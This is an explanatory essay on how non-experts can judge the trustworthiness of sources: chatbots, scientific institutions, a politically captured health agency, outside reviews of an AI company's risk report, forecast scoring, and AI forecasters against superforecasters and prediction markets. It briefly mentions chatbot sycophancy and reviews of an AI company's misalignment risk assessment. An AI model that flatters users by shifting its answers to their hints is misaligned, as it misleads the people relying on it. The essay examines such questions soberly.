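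Agreement among several chatbots may count for little because they have learned from much of the same text. Exam results are the nearest thing most chatbots have to credentials, but a pass doesn't imply the same skills in a chatbot as in a person. A law graduate who passes a professional exam has usually also learned to notice when a client has left something out. The exam doesn't test this, and examiners can assume it only because they know how people train. A regulator's clearance of a medical program for one use is closer to a licence, but it doesn't cover other uses.

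A chatbot has no salary or reputation to protect, but its developer has products to sell and wants users to come back. A user can test for sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user, by asking the same question in a new conversation while hinting at the opposite view. If the answer changes, it depends on the hint. This test is harder to use on human experts, because few would repeat a consultation and those who did would remember the first one.

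An AI system's past record may be the easiest thing about it to test. A tax adviser can ask a chatbot fifty questions from her own closed cases in an afternoon. The results show how well that version of the model answers similar questions. They are weaker evidence of how well it answers questions about employment law, and most people who ask a chatbot about tax have no closed cases to test it with.

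### The objection that the tests already require expertise

Levy accepts that these criteria are good and that people use them. But he argues that they can't help a novice decide whom to trust, because applying them reliably takes expertise that the novice lacks.

His discussion of agreement shows the problem. A novice can easily find out that most climate scientists agree about climate change. Contrarians who can't deny this say that the agreement is groupthink, so the novice has to judge whether the scientists are independent enough. But scientists always depend on each other. They write papers together, rely on measurements they couldn't make themselves, and drop lines of research because colleagues have dropped them. The healthy amount of dependence differs between, say, glaciology and computational linguistics, and judging when there is too much takes detailed knowledge of the field.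 A layperson who imagines that good scientists never defer to each other may mistake normal practice for corruption.

Citation counts have the same problem. Dissenters may have few citations because their work is poor or because journals shut them out, and readers can't tell which from the count alone.

Levy compares novices who make such judgements to experts who make confident pronouncements outside their own field, which philosophers call epistemic trespassing. He argues that both use methods unreliable enough to undermine their judgements. People can still use the criteria to extend their existing trust to new sources. Someone who trusts the national science academy can follow its recommendations to a good climatologist, but someone who trusts a contrarian website may reason just as carefully and end up trusting another contrarian. The criteria therefore help least when a person has no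 idea whom to trust or already trusts the wrong sources.

Levy concludes that philosophers should give up on the novice/expert problem and promote better epistemic trust instead. This shifts the work from individuals to the sources they turn to first, such as doctors, newspapers and public bodies. Specialists can do much of the checking, but somebody has to decide which sources deserve promotion, and the public has to trust that decision. The approach also offers little help to a juror who must reach a verdict this week.

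Levy's case is strongest against judging arguments and consensus. It is harder to extend to the eclipse, because people need no astronomy to notice the sky going dark. A test can also be useful without settling a dispute. If learning that one engineer works for the builder raises a juror's confidence in the other engineer from 50% to 60%, she has gained something, provided that such shifts are in the right direction more often than not. Whether they are is an empirical question that Levy's argument can't settle.

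### What institutional procedures add

An institution's procedures can make its conclusions more reliable than the opinions of the people inside it. Reviewers can catch errors before publication, and other laboratories can repeat an experiment. A public correction limits the damage from an error that got through. Liability gives people a reason to be careful, and independence from funders makes it easier to report bad news.

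A reader can check some signs of an institution's reliability without knowing the subject. A journal or newspaper that has published no corrections in ten years has almost certainly made mistakes it didn't publicly correct. It also helps to know whether outsiders can get the data, who appoints the reviewers, and whether the institution has ever published something its funders disliked.

Procedures such as peer review and retraction often work less well than their names suggest. In *What errors do peer reviewers detect, and does training improve their ability to detect them?* (2008), Schroter and colleagues planted nine major errors in each paper they sent to reviewers for the *BMJ*, a medical journal. The reviewers found about three per paper on average. Correction can also be slow. *The Lancet* took twelve years to retract Andrew Wakefield's 1998 paper suggesting a link between the MMR vaccine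 and autism.

### Replication rates and audits of forecasts

Large replication projects give some idea of how far to trust a single published study. In *Estimating the reproducibility of psychological science* (2015), the Open Science Collaboration repeated 100 psychology studies. Of the original studies, 97% reported statistically significant results, which would be unlikely if there were no real effect. Only 36% of the repeats produced significant results, and their effects were about half as large on average. Camerer and colleagues (2018) repeated 21 social science experiments from the prestigious journals *Nature* and *Science* and found a significant effect in the original direction for 13 of them.

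The replication rate depends heavily on the kind of claim. In *How Replicable Are Links Between Personality Traits and Consequential Life Outcomes?*, Soto (2019) replicated 87% of the 78 links he tested. A failed replication doesn't prove the original wrong, since the second team may have been unlucky or changed something important. Because these projects tested individual findings, their results should make a reader cautious about one surprising experiment in the news, but they are weak evidence about conclusions that many laboratories have reached by different methods.

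An, Jalles and Loungani (2018), in *How Well Do Economists Forecast Recessions?*, examined official and private growth forecasts for 63 countries from 1992 to 2014. Forecasters usually knew that a recession year would be worse than normal, but misjudged how much worse until the year was almost over. The two sets of forecasts were virtually identical, so an official body's authority was no reason to prefer its forecasts.

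Independence seems to matter more when a government is forecasting its own finances. *Over-optimism in Forecasts by Official Budget Agencies and Its Implications* (Frankel 2011) studied 33 countries and found that official forecasts of the budget balance were too optimistic on average, by 0.2% of GDP one year ahead and 1.5% three years ahead. Chile, whose government had to take key assumptions, including the future price of copper, from panels of outside experts, largely avoided this bias. One country is weak evidence that such panels work, but the optimistic errors elsewhere are what one would expect if finance ministries found optimism convenient.

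### Political capture

An agency is politically captured when its officials' factual conclusions start to follow the wishes of those in power. In June 2025, the US health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., dismissed all 17 members of the CDC's vaccine advisory committee and chose replacements, several of whom had criticised vaccines. He said the old committee had lost the public's trust because of conflicts of interest. Researchers writing in *JAMA* that summer found that reported conflicts on the committee had already fallen to historically low levels. In November 2025, the CDC changed a web page that had said vaccines do not cause autism. The new text said that the claim was not evidence-based.

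New leaders may legitimately change a recommendation, because recommendations depend on values as well as evidence, such as how much inconvenience is worth a small reduction in risk. Countries with access to the same studies recommend different childhood vaccines. A change to a statement of fact needs new evidence, which a layperson can look for. No major new study preceded the change to the autism page. Laypeople can also compare the agency's claims with those of bodies that don't answer to the US health secretary, such as medical associations and foreign health agencies.

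Capture of one part of an agency doesn't discredit all of it. A political appointee who rewrites a page about autism may have no influence on the staff who count flu admissions, so the agency's flu counts can stay reliable even after its vaccine advice becomes less reliable.

### An outside check on an AI company

Much of what the public knows about the risks of advanced AI comes from the companies that build it. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) assesses the dangers of the company's own models, including Claude. The report includes Claude's review of one of its risk assessments, but Claude is not an independent reviewer because Anthropic built it.

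METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that evaluates AI models, provided an outside check on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Faster progress leaves less time to find and fix safety problems. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for its evaluations, though companies give it free access to their models.

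The public version of Anthropic's report said that AI had made research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR also read the private version. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that the private version's central estimate was just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded 2. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators. The public sentence was consistent with the central estimate, but a reader could easily have taken it to mean 1.5.

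METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research. According to KSL, METR also said that the public report "overall understates" the acceleration.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make the work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster. That may be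 true, but the company under review decided what the public could see.

Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgement in place of Anthropic's, and Goldman's tests give some reason to do so. METR published conclusions that were unwelcome to the company that had given it access. Earlier in the year, METR (2026) had reviewed what Anthropic's February report said about the same risk. When it updated that review, it released both versions and explained the differences. But METR needs companies to keep inviting it, and even its own staff were unsure how large the speed-up was. According to Brinsa, most of the team thought Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, but 1.3 or 3 times as fast would not have surprised them.

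The terms on which a company gives reviewers access can affect how informative their reviews are. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from Anthropic's internal report, and they called their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could also have vetoed it. When a company has a veto, readers see only the reviews it chose not to block. Suppose ten reviewers examine a company, six approve, and the company blocks two of the four critical reviews. Readers will see 75% approval (six of eight) when the true figure is 60%. The veto doesn't make each favourable review less informative, unless the reviewer softened it for fear of being blocked.

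In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi found the August report reassuring overall because Anthropic had volunteered so many of its own mistakes. This judgment assumed that Anthropic was "not silently omitting the worst of it". Outsiders can check that assumption only if someone independent has seen the omitted material, as METR had for the section on automated research.

### Public trust and trustworthiness

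Surveys measure how much people trust institutions, which can change even when the institutions are no more or less trustworthy. Cologna and colleagues (2025), in *Trust in scientists and their role in society across 68 countries*, surveyed nearly 72,000 people and found moderately high trust, averaging 3.62 on a scale from 1 to 5. People rated scientists' competence more highly than their honesty or their openness to other views. But the questions were about scientists in general, and someone who gives them a 4 might trust a single psychology experiment too much and the evidence on vaccines too little.

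KFF, a nonprofit that studies health policy, asks Americans whether they trust the CDC to provide reliable information about vaccines. In September 2023, 63% trusted it at least a fair amount. That share fell to 50% in September 2025 and 47% in January 2026. Between the last two polls, trust among Democrats fell from 64% to 55%.

Part of this fall in trust may be an improvement in judgement, though commentators often treat it as a problem to fix. The agency had replaced its vaccine advisers and changed its statement about autism without major new evidence, so people who had trusted its vaccine information had reason to trust it less. Some of them may have done so simply because they dislike the administration, in which case they were right by luck. We can't tell from the poll whether trust fell too far or not far enough, because the pollsters didn't ask how often people expect the agency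 to be right. We also can't tell whether people stopped believing the agency's flu counts, which would probably be a mistake.

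## Scoring past predictions

A listener who has a source's past predictions and their outcomes can measure its accuracy instead of inferring it from credentials or funding. The most obvious measure, the share of predictions that came true, depends on how hard the questions were. The blog Astral Codex Ten points out that even a perfect record is unimpressive if the questions were about whether the sun would rise. Only two of the eight US flu seasons discussed earlier were severe, so someone who predicted "not severe" every autumn would have been right 75% of the time without knowing anything about flu. Counting correct predictions also gives equal credit to a forecaster who said 51% and one who said 99%.

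### The Brier and logarithmic scores

For a yes-or-no question, the Brier score counts the outcome as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, and squares the gap:

Brier score = (probability − outcome)²

A forecaster who says 80% scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't. A forecaster's overall score is the average across all their questions, and lower is better. Someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. Tournaments often use a version that doubles these scores (*A Prediction Tournament Paradox*, 2019), so scores from different sources are comparable only if they use the same scale.

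The logarithmic score, or log score, is the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what actually happened. The best possible score is 0, and all others are negative. The log score differs most from the Brier score for forecasters who are nearly certain. According to Metaculus' *Scores FAQ*, moving from 99% to 99.9% raises a forecaster's log score by 0.009 if they are right and lowers it by 2.3 if they are wrong. The same move worsens their Brier score by only 0.018 if they are wrong. Someone who gives 0% to an event that happens gets a log score of minus infinity, so Metaculus accepts only probabilities between 0.1% and 99.9%.

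Average Brier scores can mislead when the events of interest are rare. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a test with 50 questions as uncertain as a coin toss and 50 about events with a 5% chance. A forecaster who predicts every rare event perfectly but knows nothing about the coin tosses scores about 0.125. One who knows only the 5% base rate for the rare events, but scores 0.15 instead of 0.25 on the coin tosses, gets a better overall score of about 0.10, because lower is better. The first forecaster could still be more useful to someone who wants warning of epidemics or bank failures. Metaculus uses log scores partly because they are more sensitive to differences between probabilities below 10% and above 90%.

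### Why honesty gives the best expected score

Both scores are proper, which means forecasters expect their best score when they state the probability they believe. Some natural-looking rules lack this property. One such rule gives forecasters points equal to the probability they assigned to the outcome that happened, which rewards exaggeration. Someone predicting whether a fair die will land on six expects 0.72 points for the honest answer of 17%, but 0.80 for saying 5%.

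The proof for the Brier score is short. If a forecaster believes the chance is p but says q, then:

Expected Brier score = p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p)

The forecaster can't change p(1 − p), which comes from the uncertainty of the event. The term (q − p)² is zero if the forecaster says p and positive otherwise. Someone who believes 80% but says 90% therefore expects a score 0.01 worse than if they had said 80%.

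Rescaling a proper score can easily make it improper. Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds propose a Brier Index in *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*. The index is 100% times one minus the square root of the average Brier score, so always forecasting 50% gives 50% and perfect foresight gives 100%. They say the index is strictly proper because it ranks forecasters in the same order as the Brier score, but a reader of their post correctly doubted this. On a single question, someone who thinks an event is 70% likely expects an index of 58% from forecasting 70%, but 70% from forecasting 100%. This incentive to exaggerate fades as the number of questions grows, and the index is still a convenient way to report existing Brier scores.

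### Calibration and the power to tell cases apart

A forecaster is calibrated if events they call 30% likely happen about 30% of the time, and likewise for every other number they use. To measure this, put all the questions with the same stated probability into one group and find the frequency, which is the share of events in the group that happened. The Brier score then splits into two parts:

Brier score = average of (stated probability − frequency)² + average of frequency × (1 − frequency)

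The part of the score that includes the stated probability measures calibration. The rest, which *Calibeating* (2022) calls refinement, is small when the outcomes in each group are nearly all yes or nearly all no, so it measures how well the forecaster tells cases apart.

Suppose someone had given a 25% chance of a severe season before each of the eight flu seasons. Two were severe, so this forecaster was perfectly calibrated. But the forecast was the same before mild and severe seasons, so it couldn't help anyone tell them apart. The calibration part of the Brier score is 0, and the refinement part is 0.25 × 0.75, or about 0.19. A forecaster who said 100% before the two severe seasons and 0% before the others would have been equally well calibrated, with a total score of 0.

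A useful forecaster can look worse calibrated than one who only states the base rate. Paleka and colleagues imagine 100 cardinals, one of whom will become pope. A forecaster who gives each of them a 1% chance is perfectly calibrated. A better-informed forecaster gives 10% to each of five front-runners, including the eventual winner, and about 0.5% to each of the rest. One of the five wins, so events this forecaster called 10% likely happened 20% of the time. With only one pope to elect, that frequency had to be either 0% or 20%, so the apparent error is no evidence of bad judgement. The better-informed forecaster gets a better Brier score, 0.0085 compared with 0.0099, where lower is better.

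If listeners know a forecaster's record, poor calibration is often a less serious fault than failing to distinguish between cases, because they can correct for it. The weather service described earlier forecast a 60% chance of rain on two days, and it rained on one of them. On the other two days it forecast 100% and 0%, and was right both times. Its Brier score was 0.130, of which only 0.005 came from poor calibration. A listener who reads "60%" as 50% removes that 0.005. The other 0.125 remains because the service gave the same forecast for a wet day and a dry one, and the listener can't tell them apart by reinterpreting the number.

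### Comparing forecasters who answered different questions

A Brier score of 0.15 could be excellent for close elections but terrible for sunrises, because sunrises are much easier to predict. *Measuring Forecasting Skill from Text* (2020) notes that forecasters who choose their own questions can improve their average scores by choosing easy ones.

One remedy is to measure everyone against a fixed baseline. Metaculus' baseline score rescales the log score so that a forecast of 50% earns 0 and a perfect forecast earns 100. A forecast of 80% earns 68 points if the event happens and loses 132 if it doesn't. These scores are easier to read but don't correct for difficulty, since anyone can earn almost 100 points by predicting that the sun will rise. Using the base rate or the crowd's forecast as the baseline gives a fairer test.

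Metaculus' peer score compares a forecaster with everyone else who answered the same question. It is 100 times the difference between the forecaster's log score and the others' average. If three people give 90%, 70% and 50% to an event that happens, their peer scores are +42, +4 and −46. The scores on a question always add up to zero, so forecasters can't all gain from an easy one. But a score depends on who else took part, so +10 means less against beginners than against professionals.

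The fairest way to compare two forecasters is to use only questions that both answered. The timing of their forecasts also matters, because an election is easier to predict the night before than a year earlier. Metaculus accounts for this by averaging a forecaster's score over the time a question was open, with a score of zero for the days before their first forecast.

When forecasters have too few questions in common, statisticians can estimate the difficulty of each question and the skill of each forecaster together. *An IRT forecasting model* proposes this approach, borrowing a method from exam design. ForecastBench, an ongoing test of AI forecasters, also adjusts scores for difficulty. It compares AI systems with superforecasters, people chosen for their exceptional records in forecasting tournaments, who last answered its questions in 2024. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t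 Measure (Yet)* objects that the AI systems are answering entirely different questions from the superforecasters. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the result, but the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs the test, concedes the point. Its *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* describes the comparison as an extrapolation that grows less reliable over time.

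### How many questions it takes

Suppose every event has a 70% chance of happening. One forecaster always says 70% and another always says 60%. By the formula above, the first should do better by (0.6 − 0.7)², or 0.01 Brier points per question.

The difference in scores on a single question is usually much larger than that small average advantage. When an event happens, the better forecaster scores 0.09 against 0.16, a gain of 0.07. When it doesn't, they score 0.49 against 0.36, a loss of 0.13. The gain averages 0.01, but its standard deviation, the typical distance from the average, is 0.20 × √(0.7 × 0.3), or about 0.09. Over n independent questions, the standard error (the typical error of the average) is 0.09 divided by √n. An average gap of 0.01 equals two standard errors, a common threshold for ruling out chance, when n is about 340.

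The worse forecaster is ahead 35% of the time after ten questions and about 12% of the time after 100. With 340 questions, the expected gap between their scores only just reaches the threshold, so luck will leave the actual gap below it about half the time. Raising the chance of reaching the threshold to 80% takes about 680 questions.

The number of questions needed depends heavily on how far apart the forecasters' probabilities are. If the worse forecaster says 50%, about 84 questions are enough, but if they say 65%, it takes more than 1,300. *Who has the best probabilities?* (2025) gives a rule that doesn't require knowing the true chances. If two forecasters' probabilities typically differ by 0.1, their average scores over 100 questions should differ by more than 0.02 before anyone concludes that one is better. A gap of 0.02 is twice what we would expect in the example.

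People who run tournaments often recommend fewer questions than the calculation implies. A superforecaster writing in Telling the Future thinks it takes on the order of 100 to tell consistently accurate people from lucky ones (*The forecasting proficiency test*). Atanasov and Himmelstein (2023) suggest starting with thousands of forecasters, asking at least 100 questions and keeping the top 2%. These figures are compatible with the calculation, because it takes fewer questions to spot someone far better than average than to tell which of two good forecasters is better. In a spring 2026 tournament, Metaculus compared a team of AI forecasters with a team of professionals on 99 shared questions. The AI team was behind by an average of 1.25 points a question, with a 95% confidence interval from 4.87 points behind to 2.37 ahead, so the result didn't establish which team was better.

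These calculations assume that the questions are independent. A hundred questions about what a government will do next year may all depend on who wins one election, in which case a forecaster who guessed the winner will score well on most of them. Those scores are much weaker evidence of the forecaster's skill than scores on a hundred questions about unrelated subjects.

### Luck and short records

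If 1,000 people each guess ten coin flips, about one of them will get all ten right. That person's record will look impressive to anyone who doesn't know about the other guessers. Ten correct guesses would be much better evidence of skill if the person had been chosen before the flips. So when judging a forecaster with an excellent record, it helps to know how many other people were making predictions.

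Contests add another problem, because a proper score encourages honesty only in people who want a good average. Someone who wants to finish first may do better by gambling. Suppose ten questions all depend on an election that is a toss-up. An honest forecaster says 50% on each and scores 0.25. A gambler who bets on one candidate and answers every question with certainty has an even chance of scoring a perfect 0 or a 1, which is twice as bad on average. Paleka and colleagues quote the winner of a 2022 contest, who admitted to choosing his answers to maximise his chance of winning. In the simulations in *A Prediction Tournament Paradox*, the winner was less likely to be one of the best few forecasters than most people would expect.

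Since the best scores in a group usually owe something to luck, the people who earned them will tend to do less well next time. The remedy is shrinkage, which means moving each person's record towards the group's average, and moving it further when the record is short:

Estimated skill = group average + n ÷ (n + k) × (own average − group average)

Here n is the number of questions, and k is the variance (the squared standard deviation) of luck on one question divided by the variance of true skill between people. Suppose the standard deviation is 0.09 for luck, as in the example above, and 0.01 for skill. Then k is 81. If a forecaster has beaten the group by 0.030 over 20 questions, their estimated true lead is about a fifth of that, or 0.006. If another has beaten it by 0.015 over 320 questions, their estimated true lead is about four-fifths of that, or 0.012. The second forecaster is therefore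 the better choice, despite having a smaller average lead.

This is the same idea as starting with imagined successes and failures, except that the starting point comes from the group's actual results. It works only if the group is sensible. A cardiologist's short record should be adjusted towards the average for cardiologists, and a new chatbot's towards the average for similar models.

Metaculus uses a cruder correction in its tournaments. It ranks forecasters by the sum of their peer scores and gives them zero for questions they skipped. In the spring tournament, two AI forecasters had average scores high enough for the top five, which may have reflected skill or luck, but they finished 21st and 41st because they answered only 137 and 51 of the 297 questions.

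### How records get spoiled

Many predictions are too vague to score. "We could see a difficult winter" fits almost any winter, and the forecaster can decide afterwards what counted as difficult. Even careful questions can be ambiguous. When Astral Codex Ten asked a superforecaster whether the rate of colds would halve by 2040, she answered 5–10%, depending on whether the question meant half as many colds or half as many people catching one.

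People also choose which predictions to make or publish. This can hurt the records of good forecasters as well as help those of bad ones. Huang points out in *Track Records* that a top scientist may work only on extremely hard questions and so have a worse record than a mediocre colleague. Experts may also share their safe opinions less often than their controversial ones, because the public finds the controversial ones more interesting.

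Deleting failed predictions is more damaging. If a pundit makes 100 coin-toss predictions, gets 50 right and deletes 30 of the failures, the surviving record shows 50 successes out of 70, or 71%. A dishonest tipster can write to 1,024 people, tell half that a share will rise and half that it will fall, and then repeat this with only those who received the correct prediction. After ten rounds, one person has seen ten correct tips in a row. The best protection is a dated public list of every prediction from the start, kept by someone other than the forecaster.

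Scoring a prediction also requires deciding what happened, and those decisions can be wrong. Paleka and colleagues report that Polymarket, a prediction market where people bet real money, has repeatedly settled questions in mistaken or controversial ways. FutureSearch, a company that builds AI forecasters, compared its automated system for judging outcomes with an expert on 100 questions and found that the system had made four errors.

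Errors in recorded outcomes hurt confident forecasters most. Suppose 4% of outcomes are recorded wrongly. A forecaster who always knows the truth and gives it a 99.9% probability gets an average log score of −0.28, while one who knows just as much but gives it 96% gets a better score, −0.17. Forecasters therefore score best by predicting the recorded answer, which is slightly different from predicting the truth.

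### Questions an AI has already seen

The quickest way to test an AI forecaster is a backtest, in which it predicts past events as if they had not happened yet. However, its training text may already describe the outcomes. Developers publish a cutoff date for each model's training data, but Paleka and colleagues warn that these dates are unreliable and that the model's release date is a safer limit on what it might know. Even if the model can search only old web pages, the results can still hint at what happened later. When Paleka and colleagues searched for "wuhan" with results restricted to before December 2018, the city's virology institute featured prominently, probably because the search engine's ranking reflected later events.

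The choice of questions can also reveal the answer. Anyone asked in 2025 whether Queen Elizabeth would live to 100 could work out that she hadn't if they knew the question had been settled, because she would not have turned 100 until 2026. Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8% of the questions in one well-known dataset, and at least 10% in another, had shortcuts of this kind.

Even a little leaked information can greatly improve a model's score. Zhang and Stadie (2026) show in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* that a model which moves halfway from its honest forecast to the true answer gets 75% of the improvement in Brier score that it would get from knowing the answer. For example, an honest forecast of 40% for an event that happened has a Brier score of 0.36. If a faint memory of the news moves the forecast to 70%, the score falls to 0.09.

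They also planted leaks. They trained two copies of the same model on the same news-style documents about 988 forecasting questions, but removed the outcomes from one copy's documents. A single document that stated the outcome improved the other copy's Brier score by about 0.01, as much as the difference in skill between the forecasters who said 70% and 60%. With 64 such documents, the score improved by 0.063.

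Researchers usually look for leakage by checking whether a model does better on events from before its cutoff than after. Zhang and Stadie ran a version of this check on five leading models, using only questions settled at least 30 days after each model's cutoff, so none could have seen the answers. Four still did significantly better on the older questions. A model's training data is more informative about the period just after its cutoff than about later months, so accuracy can decline over time without leakage. A test can also have leakage without showing such a decline.

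To separate leakage, where a model has already seen the answers, from other effects, researchers compared models with others that couldn't have seen them. The advantage of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 over forecasts that related models had made in real time dropped by 0.078 Brier points at its December 2025 cutoff, which suggests leakage. Matched comparisons for five models found no significant leakage, but they could have missed effects smaller than about 0.05 to 0.1.

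Removing questions whose answers a model may already have known can understate its forecasting skill. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) tested three models on 568 old Metaculus questions and flagged the 27% that all three had answered correctly with more than 95% confidence. Without these questions, the Brier score of the best model, Claude, worsened from 0.161 to 0.212. But removing a forecaster's best answers always worsens its score. The Metaculus crowd's score also worsened, from 0.084 to 0.100, even though the crowd had forecast before the outcomes were known, so some of the flagged questions were probably just easy.

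The surest test is to ask about events that have not happened yet and wait for the outcomes. Even then, an AI that can search the web may find a human forecast and copy it. To prevent this, Metaculus hid its professionals' forecasts from the AI systems in its tournament. Paleka and colleagues propose giving AI systems the crowd's forecast openly and scoring how much they improve on it. A system that only copies the crowd would then score zero, which reflects that it adds nothing for a reader who has already seen the crowd's forecast.

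## The records of experts, crowds, markets and AI systems

Experts did poorly the first time a large set of their predictions was scored. For *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), the psychologist Philip Tetlock collected tens of thousands of forecasts from 284 people who commented or advised on politics and economics for a living. On average, their forecasts were less accurate than simple rules, such as assuming that recent trends would continue. Specialists did little better in their own field than well-read outsiders, and the experts the media quoted most tended to do worse than the rest.

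A US intelligence research agency then ran a forecasting tournament from 2011 to 2015. Tetlock and Barbara Mellers won it with the Good Judgment Project, a large group of volunteers whose top 2% they called superforecasters. A 2015 study by Mellers and colleagues, cited in Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, found that superforecasters looking 300 days ahead could tell events that would happen from events that wouldn't as reliably as ordinary forecasters looking 60 days ahead. Few superforecasters were professional political analysts, so selecting forecasters by reputation instead of scores would have missed most of them. Researchers now use superforecasters as the standard for AI systems.

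### AI systems against professionals

*FutureEval Spring Results* describes how Metaculus compares AI forecasters, or bots, with its professional forecasters in the FutureEval tournaments. Metaculus picks the professionals for their past accuracy and gives them three days for each question, during which they can see and discuss one another's forecasts. The bots have the last hour and a half. Metaculus forms a team from the ten bots that did best on other questions in the tournament. On yes-or-no questions, it uses each team's median forecast. The score is 100 times the difference between the two teams' log scores.

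In summer 2026 the professionals were ahead by an average of 0.26 points per question, according to *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026). The third column below shows what each season's score would mean on a yes-or-no question where the professionals gave the actual outcome a 50% chance.

| Season | AI team's score against professionals | AI team's equivalent forecast | Statistically significant? |
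|---|---|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 | 45% | Yes |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 | 46% | No |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 | 42% | Yes |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 | 41% | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | 49% | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | 50% | No |

The summer result is a tie, but Wilson's significance test implies a margin of error of about six points either way, so either team could really be several points better.

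The tie also applies only to the best bots. A team of all 274 bots lost to the professionals by 12 points, and four of the ten professionals finished ahead of every bot. Even the same model can perform differently depending on its settings. In the spring, Metaculus ran OpenAI's GPT-5.1 twice with the same instructions. The version set to reason for longer averaged 11.3 points against Metaculus' other in-house bots, and the standard version averaged 4.6. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* estimates that ordinary chatbots are about six months behind the specialised forecasting systems, so a chatbot's forecasts may be less accurate than the winning bot's.

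### The Metaculus Cup

The Metaculus Cup is a seasonal forecasting contest open to people and bots. On September 5, 2026, a bot won it for the first time, and other bots came second and fifth. The winner's developer, Jeffrey Liang, told Hindustan Times he had spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on it. CNA's *AI startup Mantic raises $25 million for superhuman forecasting* (2026) reports that Mantic, a London company, took second place. NDTV's *AI Beats Humans In Predicting Future At International Competition* (2025) reports that Mantic's system had come eighth a year earlier, when experts expected AI to match the best human forecasters by 2029. In July 2026, forecasters on Metaculus gave a bot a 15% chance of winning that summer's Cup.

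First place in one Cup is weaker evidence than results from a season of FutureEval. The Cup has only about fifty questions, and its human entrants are self-selected. The rankings also change a lot. A bot from the company Preseen came third in the spring, but Astral Codex Ten found it in 40th place partway through the summer. At that point, only two of the spring's ten best human forecasters were still in the top ten.

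How good a rank is also depends on who else is in the ranking. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that a simple bot running Claude 4.5 Sonnet placed 33rd among 1,130 people in the spring Cup, in the top 3%. But most of those people answered few questions. Among the 54 who answered more than three-quarters of the questions, the bot was also 33rd, below the middle.

Robert de Neufville, a superforecaster who works with Preseen, thinks AI systems still have worse judgement than people but make up for it with research. In Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), he describes Preseen's system reading Ethiopian election results in Amharic for one Cup question. He says the system can do in half an hour what would take him a week. If he is right, AI systems should have less of an advantage on questions where there is little to look up.

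### ForecastBench and the market price

Some of ForecastBench's questions are about data series, such as share prices, and others, called market questions, come from forecasting sites and prediction markets. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* reported that the best AI model had a Brier score of 0.101 in October 2025, against the superforecasters' 0.081 (lower is better). By July 2026, the institute could no longer statistically distinguish several systems from the superforecasters. The top system, from Cassi AI, ranked slightly above the superforecasters on the market questions, which no AI had done before. In provisional results, 17 entries ranked above the superforecasters on the data questions.

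Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the superforecasters had worked mostly alone in 2024 and hardly updated their forecasts, although working in teams is part of their usual method. It also questions whether the AI systems are forecasting at all, because ForecastBench gives participants a recent market price with each market question. One earlier model's answers correlated at 0.994 with those prices.

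*The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) measured how much the market price helps, using the baseline models that ForecastBench runs with and without it. Without the price, the models scored 51.5 on the Brier Index, barely better than always answering 50%. With it they scored 68.1, so nearly all their accuracy came from the price. Submitting the price unchanged would have scored 70.9.

Dominus also found that 442 of 527 entries did significantly worse than the market, and describes them as losing to the price they had been given. This is a little unfair, because the benchmark compares forecasts with the price on the day they are due, ten days after the price given in the question. The later price is more accurate, with a Brier score of 0.077 compared with 0.084 for the earlier one. Only two entries beat the later price by a margin that would look significant in a single test, Cassi's system by 0.022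 and the superforecasters by 0.017. Luck could easily produce two such results among 527 entries, but it is a less likely explanation here because other people had already singled out both entries before Dominus ran the test.

The best AI and human forecasters can probably improve a little on a market price, but replacing the price with an ordinary AI system's forecast will usually give a less accurate forecast.

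### How accurate prediction markets are

On a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay $1 if an event happens, so a price of 62 cents works like a forecast of 62%. Prices are well calibrated if events priced at 62 cents happen 62% of the time, and likewise for other prices. *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* (2026) examines 353 million trades on 429,000 contracts from Polymarket and Kalshi, a US exchange. It finds that calibration varies with the subject, the time left and the amount traded, so a price is more useful to someone who knows how similar contracts turned out.

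Prediction markets seemed to forecast the 2024 US election well. *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets* (2026) found that every market beat every poll-based model on the national presidential race, and that Kalshi also beat all of those models on the state and Senate races. In the final month, Polymarket's Brier scores in the seven battleground states averaged about 0.17, and Kalshi's about 0.18.

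But Donald Trump won all seven states. Anyone who had given him a 60% chance in each, without looking at a poll, would have scored 0.16. The states tend to swing together, so seven good scores may come from one correct lean towards Trump. A single election can't show whether the markets' success came from skill or luck.

The markets also did badly on some questions. Kalshi's markets on individual House districts ran for only six days with little money in them, and were less accurate. Someone who bet on control of the House using FiveThirtyEight's poll-based model would have made 32 cents per dollar at Kalshi's prices.

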